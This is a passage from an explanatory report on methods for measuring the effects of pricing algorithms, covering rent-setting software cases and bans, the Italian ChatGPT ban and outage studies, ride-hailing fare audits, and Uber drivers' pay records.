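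The argument does expose a weakness in the conduct test. Calder-Wang and Kim allow costs to rise as a building fills up, but their demand model lets tenants move into any building, even a full one, which could exaggerate how much landlords gain by coordinating. The test also assumes that a landlord's costs don't depend on rivals, but they may. Part of the cost of renting out an apartment today is losing the chance of a better-paying tenant next month, and that chance is worth more when rival buildings are full. Calder-Wang and Kim think such timing matters less for year-long leases than for hotel rooms or airline seats, but they advise against using their test in markets where it matters a great deal.

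Doane and colleagues disclose that Froeb and Tschantz have consulted on algorithmic price-fixing cases, but do not name the clients. Doane is affiliated with two consulting firms, Berkeley Research Group and Competition Economics. Doane and colleagues do not state who, if anyone, funded their article. A real estate research centre at the Wharton School supported Calder-Wang and Kim's study.

Another critic, Ezrielev (2025), objects in *Is There an Economic Justification for the Attacks on Rent Algorithms?* to how Calder-Wang and Kim identified adopters and to their assumption that a company, once it adopts the software, uses it for all its apartments from then on. He is the founder of a firm called Elevecon, and his article has no funding statement. Calder-Wang and Kim reply to such concerns that wrongly counting a building as a user inflates only the joint-profit markup, which should make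 coordination harder to find. That is reasonable if the errors are unrelated to rents, but they may be related.

Ezrielev also doubts that landlords could sustain high rents when any of them can reject a recommendation. According to him, the Justice Department's complaint shows that users reject more than half. This conflicts with the 80 to 90% acceptance rate reported elsewhere, but the two figures may count different things. The CEA points out that rejecting a recommendation takes effort because users have to give a business reason separately for each floor plan. If landlords reject many recommendations, full coordination becomes less likely, but the test also favours partial coordination over none.

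He also cites the rise in national rental occupancy from 90.0% to 93.7% between 2011 and 2024, whereas coordination should have lowered it. But many things affected occupancy over those years, including the recovery from the financial crisis, and a national average has no comparison group.

### Reading the source code instead

Even a decisive conduct test would not show how landlords came to charge rents that maximize their joint profit. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a programmer may have written the software to maximize joint profit, that algorithms may have learned not to undercut each other, or that the software may rely on a wrong estimate of demand. Rents and occupancy rise together when demand is strong, so an analysis of past records that ignores changes in demand will underestimate how much higher rents deter tenants. Software that uses this estimate will recommend excessive rents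 to every customer, without anyone intending it.

Someone with access to the software could investigate these possibilities directly, as happened in a California lawsuit against Yardi, the smallest of the three suppliers in Calder-Wang and Kim's data. Tenants alleged that landlords gave Yardi confidential rents on the understanding that its software would use them to recommend rents to competitors. Yardi handed over the source code of the program, Revenue IQ, at the start of the case.

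On 6 October 2025 the Alameda County Superior Court ruled for Yardi without a trial. The judge found that the code could not use one client's confidential rents to set recommendations for another. Yardi's agents collected competitors' rents by telephoning landlords and posing as prospective tenants. Clients usually chose three to five comparable properties themselves. One optional feature used figures drawn from nationwide data, but only to predict how many apartments would be available in 30 days.

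The tenants then argued that landlords had broken the law merely by adopting the same software to "beat the market". The judge disagreed, because there was no evidence that the landlords had agreed with each other to use it or to follow its recommendations. He drew on a federal appeal court's decision that hotels in Las Vegas could license the same pricing software. The tenants' case was the first algorithmic price-fixing case to reach summary judgment, according to Inside Class Actions' *California court rejects first algorithmic price fixing case to reach summary judgment* (2025). In November Yardi made the same argument about its code in a federal case in Washington state, as Dixon (2025) reports in *Yardi Looks To Calif. Win In Wash. Rent-Fixing Suit*.

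The ruling does not contradict the conduct test. Calder-Wang and Kim tested users of YieldStar and LRO, while the court examined Revenue IQ. The court also considered different questions, namely whether the landlords had an agreement and whether the software passed confidential data between them. It did not examine whether rents had gone up. RealPage settled the federal case against it in November 2025, so no court in that case decided whether its products raised rents.

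Rent records do not show whether RealPage's software uses the elasticity for one building or for all its users together, but inspecting the software could. The source code alone might not be enough, because software that misjudges demand through careless analysis contains no instruction to coordinate and need not share anyone's confidential data. To find the error, an inspector would need the software's estimated elasticities and the data behind them, to compare with how tenants respond when a single building raises its rent.

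## What happens when a system is withdrawn: bans, settlements and outages

Withdrawing rent-setting software helps researchers estimate what rents would be without it, which they can't learn by inspecting how the software sets rents. If the software was raising rents, removing it should lower them relative to rents in places that keep it. Since October 2024, more than a dozen American cities, counties and states have restricted rent-setting software, and RealPage has agreed to limits that apply nationwide.

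### Running the comparison in reverse

A withdrawal study is difference-in-differences applied to the end of a system's use instead of the beginning:

withdrawal effect = (change where the system is removed) − (change where it stays)

Suppose an adoption study finds that software raised rents by $40 a month, and a city then bans it. Over the next year, monthly rents rise by $50 at the buildings that used it and by $80 at similar buildings in cities without a ban. The withdrawal effect is −$30, so three-quarters of the original increase has reversed.

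A ban is a useful check on selection, because a landlord that bought the software expecting demand to grow has no particular reason to lower its rents when a city council bans the software years later. But councils tend to pass bans when rents are climbing, and rents in those cities may have been changing differently from rents elsewhere.

Withdrawing a system may also reverse only part of its effect. A landlord who has learned from the software that tenants will pay $1,900 can keep charging $1,900 without it. If neighbouring landlords are used to not undercutting each other, each may wait for another to cut first. Tenants on a 12-month lease see no change until they renew. A small withdrawal effect could therefore mean that the software did little harm or that the harm continued after the software was withdrawn.

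### What the bans forbid

San Francisco's ban on rent-setting software took effect on 14 October 2024. According to the City of San Francisco's *Algorithmic devices that set rent are prohibited in San Francisco*, it covers software that makes calculations from competitors' private data, such as the rents tenants actually pay, occupancy rates and lease dates. RealPage responded by removing that data from its calculations for the city, but its customers could still use the software to get recommendations based on public data.

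Several other cities did the same, as a survey of local laws shows (Morgan Lewis, *Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Litigation Expands Under New State and Local Laws*, 2026). Philadelphia's version bans software that collects private data on rents, supply and occupancy and then recommends rents (Castillo, Rogers and Rizzo, *Legal And Legislative Challenges To Landlords’ Use Of Algorithmic Pricing Gain Traction*, 2025).

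New York State's law is broader. It took effect on 15 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Algorithmic Rent Pricing Ban Goes Into Effect Under New Law* (2025). The passage quoted in Patterson Belknap's *The Uncertain Fate of Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) forbids owners from adjusting rents on software recommendations and makes no exception for public data. RealPage sued in November 2025 to block the law, arguing that it violates freedom of speech. California's state law also covers public data, according to GlobeSt's *Decoding San Diego's New Apartment Rent Algorithm Ordinance* (2025).

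| Place | In force | What the law restricts |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 14 October 2024 | Software using competitors' private data |
| Philadelphia | February 2025 | Software using competitors' private data |
| San Diego | June 2025 | Software using competitors' private data |
| Seattle | July 2025 | Specified "coordinating services" |
| New York State | 15 December 2025 | Adjusting rents on software's recommendation |
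| California | 1 January 2026 | Pricing software using public or private data |
| Portland, Oregon | February 2026 | Algorithm-assisted coordination of rents |
| Minneapolis | 1 March 2026 | Software using competitors' private data |

Landlords do not always change their practices on the date a law takes effect. Morgan Lewis dates Berkeley's ban to January 2026, but Shelterforce's *Legislators Push Back Against Rent Setting Software* (2025) reports that, after RealPage sued, the city had voted to pause it until March. Tenants in San Francisco, San Diego, Seattle and Philadelphia have since sued, alleging that landlords used banned products after the laws took effect. If they are right, a study that relies on the legal dates would count some buildings as having lost the software when they still had it.

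### The federal settlement with RealPage

The Department of Justice and RealPage filed their proposed settlement on 24 November 2025. RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and paid no damages, according to *Deal emerges from antitrust lawsuit that alleged landlords used pricing software* (Rico, 2025). The *Competitive Impact Statement* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2025) explains the terms, which treat two stages of the software's operation differently.

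When RealPage's software calculates a rent for a building, it may no longer use private data from competing landlords, with narrow exceptions. For example, it may use data from another owner's building for a new building with no history, but only if the two are in different metropolitan areas. RealPage may still train the models that predict supply and demand on competing landlords' private data if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Its current models are not allowed to distinguish between areas smaller than a state.

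The settlement also changes how the software limits its recommendations. The Department alleged that the software would not recommend rents below a minimum based on competitors' rents but could recommend rents above the corresponding maximum. RealPage must now let landlords allow recommendations equal leeway in both directions, and it may not reward landlords for accepting them.

Most of these changes were due within 180 days of a court order accompanying the proposed judgment, so the deadline was late May 2026 at the earliest. A monitor chosen by the Department will check compliance for three years, with a possible extension of 18 months, and report to the Department annually. The monitor will check which data and features the software uses, but not whether rents fall, so the Department would need separate evidence on rents to know whether the judgment is adequate. If it turns out to be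 inadequate, the Department can seek further remedies within five years. The judgment itself lasts seven years, though the Department can end it after four.

People disagree about how much the settlement changes in practice. Taft, a law firm, tells landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they can carry on mostly as before. If so, finding no change in rents would be weak evidence of how much harm the software did earlier.

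The settlement is also hard to study because it applies everywhere at once, leaving no unaffected city for comparison. In a statement about a separate settlement with Nevada, RealPage says it had already removed other landlords' private data from rent calculations for all its customers. Some landlords acted even earlier, including a large real estate trust that told its suppliers to stop pooling its data after the Department sued in August 2024, as Multifamily Dive reports. Others are changing later, including Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments and agreed to similar limits in July 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026).

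### Rising rents after the bans

No credible study has yet estimated how any of these bans or the settlement affected rents. The literature review in Ranade's June 2026 paper cites research on adoption and on RealPage's purchase of LRO, but none on a ban. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million in October 2026. Those payments can't substitute for an estimate, because the parties negotiated the sums and no trial established how much renters had overpaid.

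The Washington Examiner's *The tech ban driving up housing prices* (24 June 2026) blames bans on algorithmic rent-setting for rising asking rents in New York City, up 7.3% in a year, and San Francisco, up 16.9%. This compares each city only with itself a year earlier, so it can't separate the ban's effect from everything else that changed that year. KQED's *This SF Renter Is Trying to Beat the AI-Fueled Housing Boom* puts San Francisco's increase at more than 20% and attributes it to the AI industry's growth.

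The dates do not fit the argument either. San Francisco's ban had been in force for about eight months when the year in question began, so the comparison includes no period before the ban. New York's law took effect about halfway through the year.

The 16.9% increase in San Francisco's average rent also seems too large to be an effect of the ban. RealPage said in 2024 that its products served only 10% of the city's rental homes. If the ban had affected only those homes, their rents would have had to rise by about 169% to produce that increase. Other suppliers' customers and neighbouring landlords may have reacted too, but hardly enough to explain the rest of it.

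A ban could still raise rents somewhat. RealPage's lawyer, Stephen Weissman, argues that the private data included rents that were typically lower than advertised ones. Software that uses only advertised rents might overestimate what competitors charge and recommend higher rents. This hypothesis is reasonable, but a citywide rent increase during a boom does not test it.

People who blame the software for high rents can make the same mistake. Resnikoff (2026) notes in *Every Causal Claim is a Counterfactual* that RealPage has advertised revenue gains of 2 to 7%, while the median rent in Washington, D.C. rose by 59% between 2001 and 2018. Even if the software had made 2018 rents 7% higher, they would have risen by about 49% without it.

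### What a sound study would need

A better study would compare buildings rather than cities. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination adds an extra markup of about 1.4% of rent. If a ban removed all of it from 10% of a city's apartments, the average rent would fall by only 0.14%, far too little to detect while rents are rising by 17%. Researchers would need to know which buildings used the software before the ban and compare them with other buildings in the same city. Subtracting the same difference in a city without a ban gives a triple difference. The table shows invented changes in rent over the same period.

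| | Buildings with the software before the ban | Other buildings | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| City with a ban | +15.5% | +16.5% | −1.0 |
| City without a ban | +4.0% | +3.5% | +0.5 |
| Difference | | | **−1.5** |

The 15.5% rent increase includes the effect of a boom in the city with the ban. Subtracting the 4.0% increase at similar buildings in the other city leaves 11.5 points, which still include that effect, so neither figure shows that the ban raised rents. The triple difference removes the effect of the boom and finds that the ban lowered rents by 1.5 points. This method assumes that, without the ban, the gap between the two kinds of building would have changed equally in both cities. That assumption could fail in San Francisco, because buildings that use the software tend to be newer and well-paid AI workers may prefer newer buildings.

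If buildings without the software also cut their rents to keep up, the triple difference will understate the ban's benefit. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing neighbourhoods where many buildings used the same product with neighbourhoods where few did. If the software had been coordinating rents, the ban should lower rents and raise occupancy most where use was highest. Signed rents would be better data than asking rents, which leave out free months.

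Each building's actual switch-off date also matters. Morgan Lewis advises landlords to document when each property stopped using prohibited data, because the date affects their liability. If the current lawsuits make those records public, researchers will have far better dates than the laws provide. They will still have few cities to study, and having many buildings in one city does not make up for that, because a local boom affects them all.

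Even a well-designed study might not settle whether rent-setting software caused harm. A ban on sharing private data leaves the forecasting in place, so it is a fairly clean test of whether sharing data raised rents. But if the software misjudges demand, the ban might not correct that. If rents did not fall after a ban, the software might have been harmless, or the ban might have left the harmful part in place.

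### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Interruptions to AI services are easier to date. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country and restored it on 28 April. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used the sudden announcement to study programmers' output. They collected hourly records from more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a code-sharing website, in Italy and other European countries, and compared the change in Italian users' output with the change elsewhere.

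The output of Italian programmers fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy banned ChatGPT, then recovered. Kreitmeir and Raschky also studied how people got around the block, using daily data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides a user's location. They compared Italy with a synthetic control, a weighted average of other countries chosen to match Italy before the ban, and found that use of tools for evading the block rose significantly. Many programmers may therefore have regained access, so the recovery in output does not show that they could manage without ChatGPT.

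The 50% figure is hard to believe as a measure of what ChatGPT contributed. The service had been public for only four months, and even if every programmer who used it had stopped work completely, they would have had to account for half of all Italian programmers' output to cause a fall that large. Some of the fall may reflect time spent finding a way around the block, and two days is a very short measurement period.

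Kreitmeir and Raschky's later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), found a different pattern in daily data on over 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced Italian users produced more and better code in the short term after the ban, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. Both studies concern a chatbot much less capable than current ones, so neither measures how much programmers would lose from a ban today.

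### Outages and dependence

Technical failures remove a service without any political decision and often without warning, so users have little time to find a way around them. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that stock trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. It fell more for companies that had released news just before or during the outage, when investors would have most use for a tool that reads and summarizes. This is good evidence that some investors relied on the chatbot. Outages can mislead if heavy use causes them, since markets may be unusually busy at the same time. Users who switch to another company's model also make dependence look smaller than it is.

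The fall in trading does not show whether investors were better or worse off with the chatbot. An outage of a few hours also could not reveal harm that builds up slowly. Margins at German fuel stations took about a year to rise clearly after both stations in a two-station market adopted pricing software. If that software failed for an afternoon, managers would probably leave prices where they were, and a study of the outage would find no effect.

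Slow harm can make a tool look more valuable. Suppose a programmer completed 10 tasks a week before using an AI assistant and completes 14 with it, but has lost some skill and manages only 7 when it is unavailable. An outage study would put the assistant's benefit at 7 tasks a week. Compared with never having had the assistant, the programmer gains only 4, and the other 3 are tasks the programmer could once do alone. To separate the gain from the lost skill, researchers would need records from before the programmer started using the assistant, or a comparison with similar programmers who never did.

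## Test accounts and volunteers: auditing ride fares

In an audit study, researchers send a system controlled requests or gather its outputs from users, so they don't have to wait for an event such as a ban or an outage. Ride-hailing apps suit this method because anyone with an account can check a fare without taking the ride.

### What an audit controls

A fare can depend on the route, the moment of the request, local supply and demand, and the account used. An auditor can test the effect of the account by requesting the same ride at the same moment from several accounts. The other three factors are then equal, so any difference in fares must come from the accounts. To test the effect of location, the auditor uses identical accounts and moves some of them a few streets away. Selection, the main problem in the fuel and rent studies, does not arise if the auditor decides which account sends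 which request.

Real requests are never perfectly simultaneous, so the auditor also needs to know how much fares vary between accounts that are alike. Suppose fares for the same ride average $21.20 for accounts with a long trip history and $20 for new accounts. The auditor can split the new accounts into two random groups and compare their average fares. If these often differ by $1 or more, the $1.20 gap may be chance, but if they agree to within a few cents, trip history probably matters.

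### Forty-three copies of the Uber app

*Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2015) was the first in-depth audit of Uber. At the time, Uber charged set rates for time and distance, and raised fares by a "surge multiplier" when demand was high. The researchers wrote a script that imitated the Uber app on 43 accounts. Every five seconds it sent Uber's server a location for each account, and the server replied with the eight nearest cars of each type, the estimated wait and the multiplier. They spread the accounts over midtown Manhattan for two weeks in April 2015 and then over downtown San Francisco for two more.

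Before the main study, the researchers placed all 43 accounts at a single spot for an hour, and repeated this at random places in both cities. Every account received the same cars, waits and multipliers, so they could attribute later differences between accounts to location. In places where they expected no surge, such as residential streets at 4am, the multiplier stayed at 1 for the whole hour, which suggests the accounts were not creating a surge themselves.

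Uber published no figures on cars or bookings, so the researchers tested their method on New York taxis. They replayed the city's 2013 taxi records in a simulator that, like Uber's server, showed only the eight nearest cars. The method detected 97% of the taxis and 95% of the bookings. This is good evidence that they saw most Uber cars, but weaker evidence about Uber bookings, because an Uber car disappears from the app both when its driver accepts a passenger and when the driver logs off, and the simulated taxis rarely logged off.

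The researchers mapped where prices changed by querying Uber's data feed for developers at neighbouring points over eight days and grouping the points whose surge multipliers always matched. The groups formed oddly shaped areas, each with its own multiplier, which Uber had probably drawn by hand. About 90% of surges in February 2015 lasted a multiple of five minutes, so Uber was evidently updating prices on a five-minute clock. Fares surged 14% of the time in Manhattan and 57% of the time in San Francisco. Around Times Square, riders could have found a lower multiplier within a short walk 10 to 20% of the time.

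In April, accounts began to receive a different multiplier from others in their area for 20 to 30 seconds at a time. About 90% of these episodes affected only one account. When the researchers told Uber, its engineers found a bug that sent some customers out-of-date prices. The episodes had resembled personalized pricing, but they affected accounts at random, and the different multiplier always matched the one from the previous five minutes. Two people can therefore get different fares for the same request without the platform intending it.

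Chen and colleagues also measured how drivers and riders responded to surges. They compared periods when every area had the same multiplier with periods when one area's was at least 0.2 higher than its neighbours'. The share of newly available cars that appeared in the surging area rose by 3.7% on average. But in five of the six areas studied, more of the cars already there drove away. Fewer cars disappeared from the app, which suggests fewer bookings. The researchers conclude that surges had a small positive effect on the supply of cars and a large negative effect on demand.

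That conclusion is less certain than the findings on how Uber set prices, because the researchers controlled where their accounts were but not where surges happened. A surging area may also have heavy traffic, for example, which keeps drivers out regardless of the fare.

### What 174 volunteers were offered

Emulated accounts have no customer history. To find out what real customers are offered, Consumer Reports recruited 174 volunteers for *Different Prices for the Same Ride*. The volunteers priced more than 40 Uber and Lyft routes in March and April 2026, when both apps showed a single upfront fare for each trip, calculated by an algorithm. Between 33 and 65 people took part in each of three virtual tests, according to the lead reporter, Derek Kravitz, in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026). In each test, they looked up the same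 ride, usually within six minutes of each other, and sent in screenshots.

The article originally reported a median difference of 49.8% between the highest and lowest price groups across the 30 routes in the virtual tests. Uber then used the anonymized data to identify the volunteers in its own records and reported three mistakes. One volunteer had requested quotes for rides booked in advance, which usually cost more. Removing that person's five quotes lowered the median to 42.4%.

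Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026) points out that a measure that five quotes can change so much is fragile. The gap between the highest and lowest fares also tends to grow as more people check. If fares vary randomly around an average with a standard deviation of 5%, the expected gap is about 15% among 10 volunteers and 22% among 50.

Discounts seem to account for much of the gap between volunteers' fares. In Phoenix, 18 volunteers recorded Uber fares at 5:47pm. The fares ranged from about $55 to $60 before discounts, a 9% difference, and from $41.21 to $56.96 after discounts, a 38% difference. In Atlanta, Lyft quoted 37 volunteers either about $12.93 or $14.99 in the same minute, and discounts then lowered some fares to as little as $2.28. Both companies say they tailor promotions to customers but do not personalize base fares, and Consumer Reports does not dispute this.

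The investigation also classed 12.4% of the advertised discounts as fake. In these cases, the discounted fare was higher than the median undiscounted fare for the same ride, according to a Consumer Reports (2026) letter asking the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Uber objects that a rider who gets $1 off a $12 fare has saved $1, even if the median fare on that route is $10. The objection is fair, because the test will flag some real discounts whenever base fares vary.

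It does not explain what happened to a volunteer named Tessa. Uber showed her a fare of $65.95 with $82.08 crossed out, while 40 others on the same route saw fares between $65.93 and $65.99. A real discount on a higher fare would be unlikely to match everyone else's price so closely. Uber says the banner on her screen, "Fares lower than usual", compares the fare with past fares and does not advertise a discount. If so, the dispute is about whether the crossed-out price misleads people. A better test of a discount would look for accounts that were offered the crossed-out price as their actual fare at about the same time.

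In Portland, Oregon, volunteers bought rides from drivers waiting nearby, then they and the drivers compared receipts. The companies kept between 43% and 49.5% of each fare. Uber puts its share at about 20% after insurance costs, and argues that the test inflated the figure because drivers earn more when they travel further to a pickup. Experts told Consumer Reports that insurance is an ordinary business cost. The objection about distance is reasonable, because the test kept pickup distances close to zero, which is unusual for real trips.

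### Did the test itself raise fares?

Lyft's main objection is that the volunteers changed the prices they were trying to measure. Patil (2026), who runs Lyft's marketplace, writes in *Let's Talk About Lyft Pricing* that when several people check one route at the same moment, the company's algorithm treats it as a surge in demand. Uber makes a similar argument and adds that the timing was too imprecise. A screenshot shows the time only to the minute, and the app holds each fare for a while, so two screenshots from 5:47pm can show fares from different moments.

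In Chen and colleagues' same-spot test, 43 accounts did not change the multiplier, which is some evidence against the crowding argument. But those accounts only opened the app and never asked for a fare to a particular destination, and Uber has since changed its pricing system. Wilson, one of the three researchers, told Consumer Reports that a few dozen people might have a dramatic effect in a very busy area at rush hour, but that this did not apply to the tests.

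A control test could check the claim directly. Two accounts price a route at set times. At half of those times, chosen at random, 50 other accounts price the same route just beforehand. Then

crowd effect = (the two accounts' average fare with the crowd) − (their average fare without it)

If the average fare is $20.60 with the crowd and $20 without it, crowding raises fares by 3%, far too little to explain a gap of 42%. Even a large crowding effect would create a gap only if it affected some volunteers and not others, so the auditor should also record the order of the requests. If the companies are right, fares should rise as more requests come in.

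Software can time requests far more precisely than people taking screenshots. Researchers at Princeton are studying variation in Uber's prices with a browser extension that runs searches on a schedule. Uber may be able to answer the question sooner, because it has already matched the volunteers to its own records, which should show when each request arrived.

### The same trip on two apps

An audit can also keep the customer the same and vary the company. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *Leaving Money on the Dashboard*, Fossett, Luca and Xu (2025) compared Uber and Lyft prices in New York City over a week in February 2025. They sampled trips from city records so that the times and places matched real demand, then priced each trip on both apps from one phone, using new accounts with identical details. They varied which app they checked first and left at least two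 minutes between trips so that one check would not affect the next.

Across 2,238 trips, base fares on the two apps differed by $3.53 on average, or about 14%. Neither app was consistently cheaper, and higher fares did not generally mean shorter waits. ThePrint's *Americans losing money on cabs* reports that a Washington Post columnist also found an average gap of 14% over 80 rides in San Francisco. Yet in separate data on 4,016 mobile devices, users checked both apps on only 16% of the days they opened either one.

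From these figures, Fossett and colleagues estimate what New York riders lose by not comparing:

lost savings = trips per year × share made without comparing × average saving from comparing

= 202.7 million × 0.84 × $1.78 ≈ $303 million

The average saving is about half the average gap because a rider who has already opened the cheaper app saves nothing by checking the other. The estimate treats checking as free. The paper values a rider's time at $28.80 an hour and assumes that a check takes a minute, so each check costs 48 cents. Subtracting this cost lowers the total to about $220 million. The estimate also holds fares fixed, although both companies might change them if every rider compared prices.

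Patil cites this research as showing that fares differ because two marketplaces are reacting to different conditions. The audit did not test that explanation, since it recorded fares and wait times but not the number of drivers or ride requests.

All these figures exclude discounts. Uber offered the test account a discount on 90% of trips, and from the third day the discount was consistently about 30%. Lyft offered none. With 30% off, Uber's average fare would have been about $17, compared with $24 at Lyft. Fossett and colleagues suggest that Uber may have been trying to encourage bookings from an account that kept checking fares but never booked.

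Checking fares without booking may also have attracted promotions for Consumer Reports' volunteers. Nearly half of their fares came with a discount or apparent saving. Among actual rides in 2025, only 12% of Uber's and 21% of Lyft's had an advertised discount, according to a University of Nevada, Las Vegas analysis that Consumer Reports cites. Part of the difference may come from counting "Fares lower than usual" banners as discounts. But if checking without booking does attract promotions, virtual tests will exaggerate how common promotions are.

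### From price gaps to gains and losses

Whether a price gap harms riders depends on what they would have paid without it. Suppose a platform charges one rider $16 and another $24 for the same trip. If a single price would have been $20, the first rider gains $4 and the second loses $4. If it would have been $25, both are better off with unequal prices, and if it would have been $15, both are worse off. An audit would find the same 50% gap in all three cases. Consumer Reports accepts in its letter that some riders may benefit from personalized prices.

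Juan Camilo Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, estimated the missing comparison for surge pricing using Uber's own records from Houston in March and April 2017, when Uber was the only ride-hailing platform there. His model includes riders' decisions about whether to open the app and request a trip, drivers' decisions about when to work and where to wait, and a matching process that determines how long each pickup takes.

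In his October 2020 draft, Castillo measured responses to price by using Uber's rounding of its multipliers, which meant that nearly identical conditions could produce different fares. If the algorithm rounds to the nearest tenth, for example, calculated values of 1.24 and 1.26 become 1.2 and 1.3. Supply and demand are almost the same in both cases, so differences in what riders and drivers do next must come mainly from the price. Castillo found that drivers were more likely to move to areas with high surge prices. Chen and colleagues had no such rounding to use, and their results on this were inconclusive.

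He then simulated the same market with uniform pricing, in which fares depend only on a trip's distance and duration and Uber chooses the overall level. The table shows the effect of surge pricing relative to uniform pricing, as a percentage of gross revenue.

| | 2020 draft | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Riders | +5.25 | +3.57 |
| Drivers | −1.81 | −0.98 |
| Uber's current profits | −1.77 | −0.50 |
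| Total | +1.59 | +2.15 |

The draft's figures imply revenue of about $12 a trip. At that revenue, the published estimates imply that surge pricing left riders about 43 cents a trip better off and drivers about 12 cents worse off. Riders at all income levels gained, while drivers who worked long hours, especially women, lost the most. Tang reports a similar divide from his own research in *Does surge pricing really help ride-sharing drivers earn more?* Under surge pricing, full-time drivers earned 7.8% less a week, while part-time drivers worked longer and earned 21.3% more.

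According to the draft, riders gained partly because cars arrived sooner and went to the people willing to pay most for them. Riders also gained from lower average fares, since uniform pricing would require Uber to charge more all day to avoid running short of cars at busy times. The lower fares reduced drivers' earnings.

This result depends on the assumption that, without surge pricing, Uber would choose the uniform fare that is best for riders. A city that banned surge pricing might get a different fare. Houston also had only one platform, so the study cannot show how competition changes the outcome. Because the study compares surge pricing with uniform fares, it provides little evidence about whether riders gain from the personalized discounts that Consumer Reports found.

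### What audits miss

If an algorithm raises everyone's fare by 10%, auditors who compare accounts will find no difference between them. They can detect the increase only if they started recording fares before it happened, and they still have to work out whether the algorithm or something else, such as higher insurance costs, caused it.

Companies also limit what outsiders can test. In 2015 Lyft revealed its surge prices only after a rider requested a car, so Chen and colleagues decided they could not audit Lyft ethically. Uber's driver app showed a map of surge areas, but drivers had to sign an agreement not to collect data from it. Uber also identified the Consumer Reports volunteers, and a platform that can recognize testers could treat them differently.

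Some effects take longer to appear than an audit lasts. Hall, Horton and Knoepfle (2023), in *Ride-Sharing Markets Re-Equilibrate*, found that when Uber raised fares, drivers at first earned more per hour, then began to work more hours. Passengers' waits got shorter, but probably not by enough to make up for the higher fares. An audit in the first week would have recorded the new fares but missed the later changes in drivers' hours and passengers' waits.

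Audits also miss people who stop using the service. Suppose 1,000 people each take one ride a week at $20, the fare rises to $24, and 150 of them stop riding. An audit records the $4 increase, which costs the remaining 850 riders $3,400 a week, but it doesn't record that the 150 left or how they now travel. By the usual economic measure, each of them loses less than $4 a week, since they chose to stop riding rather than pay $4 more. That measure can badly understate the harm to someone who misses a medical appointment because they cannot afford the fare. Neither test accounts nor volunteers who still use the apps can reveal such losses, so researchers would need to survey former riders or follow a group of riders from before the fare increase.

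## Before-and-after evidence from drivers' own records

A platform's own records on its drivers can go back years, whereas a fare audit can't show what drivers earned before the audit began. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) uses such records to compare Uber drivers' pay in the UK before and after the company introduced dynamic pricing in 2023.

Before dynamic pricing, a trip's fare depended on its distance and duration, and Uber kept a fixed percentage, first 20% and later 25%. Under dynamic pricing, Uber sets the passenger's fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, based on the location, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors that it does not disclose. Uber also stopped telling drivers what passengers had paid and barred them from asking, so drivers could no longer work out the company's share of a fare.

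### Using data-protection rights

People in the UK and the EU have a legal right to a copy of the personal data an organization holds on them. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit, requested data from Uber on behalf of drivers who volunteered. The BBC's *Uber fares up despite driver income decline* reports that the group is run by James Farrar, a former Uber driver who campaigned successfully for drivers to be treated as workers rather than as self-employed.

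The requests produced records of more than 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers from 2016 to 2024. Uber typically sent 40 to 45 files per driver. The files had no number linking a payment to its trip, so the researchers matched payments to trips by timestamp.

They calculated hourly pay in two ways. The first counts all the time drivers are logged in and ready to accept a trip, which an employment tribunal had ruled is working time, a view the UK Supreme Court upheld in 2021. The second, which Uber uses, counts only the time spent driving to a pickup or carrying a passenger. From 2020 to 2024, pay averaged £15.98 an hour by the tribunal's definition and £29.46 by Uber's, before fuel, insurance and other costs. Only the hours differ between the two figures, so drivers must have spent about 46% of their working time waiting.

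### Lower pay and longer waits

The table compares the year before dynamic pricing with the year after. The pay figures are adjusted for inflation, and the last row is calculated from the two above it.

| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour, including waiting | £22.20 | £19.06 | −14% |
| Pay per hour, excluding waiting | £37.01 | £35.91 | −3% |
| Share of working time spent waiting | 40% | 47% | +7 points |

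Most of the fall in hourly pay came from longer waits. If drivers had still spent 40% of their time waiting, pay would have fallen by about 66p an hour instead of £3.14. This matters for inferring the effect of Uber's algorithm because the algorithm sets the pay for each trip, but waiting time also depends on how many drivers and passengers there are.

Binns and colleagues report that waiting time has risen by over an hour a week since 2022. The pay figures imply a larger increase, of about an hour a day for a driver who spends five hours a day on pickups and trips. The study charts waiting time in hours per day, so "week" may be a mistake.

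### Did Uber take a larger share?

After the change, Uber's mean share of the fare was still 25%, but its median share was 29%. On some trips Uber kept more than half the fare, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber told the BBC that its average weekly share had "remained stable for several years", which is consistent with the mean.

Uber can keep a larger share of total fares even when the mean percentage it takes per trip is stable. If it keeps 15% of a £10 fare and 35% of a £30 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it keeps £12 of the £40, or 30%. Binns and colleagues found in the drivers' records that Uber took a higher percentage of higher fares.

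They also calculated how much Uber kept for each hour that drivers spent on pickups and trips. This rose by 38%, from £8.47 between January 2020 and February 2022 to £11.70 between March 2023 and October 2024. The increase is a poor measure of the effect of dynamic pricing. Uber's records did not contain usable fares for the year before the change, so the earlier period ends a year before dynamic pricing began. That period also includes 2020, when Uber's commission was 20%, and the rise to 25% was unrelated to dynamic pricing. The researchers do not state whether they adjusted these figures for inflation. If they did not, inflation accounts for much of the increase, because UK retail prices rose by more than a quarter between the middle of the first period and the middle of the second.

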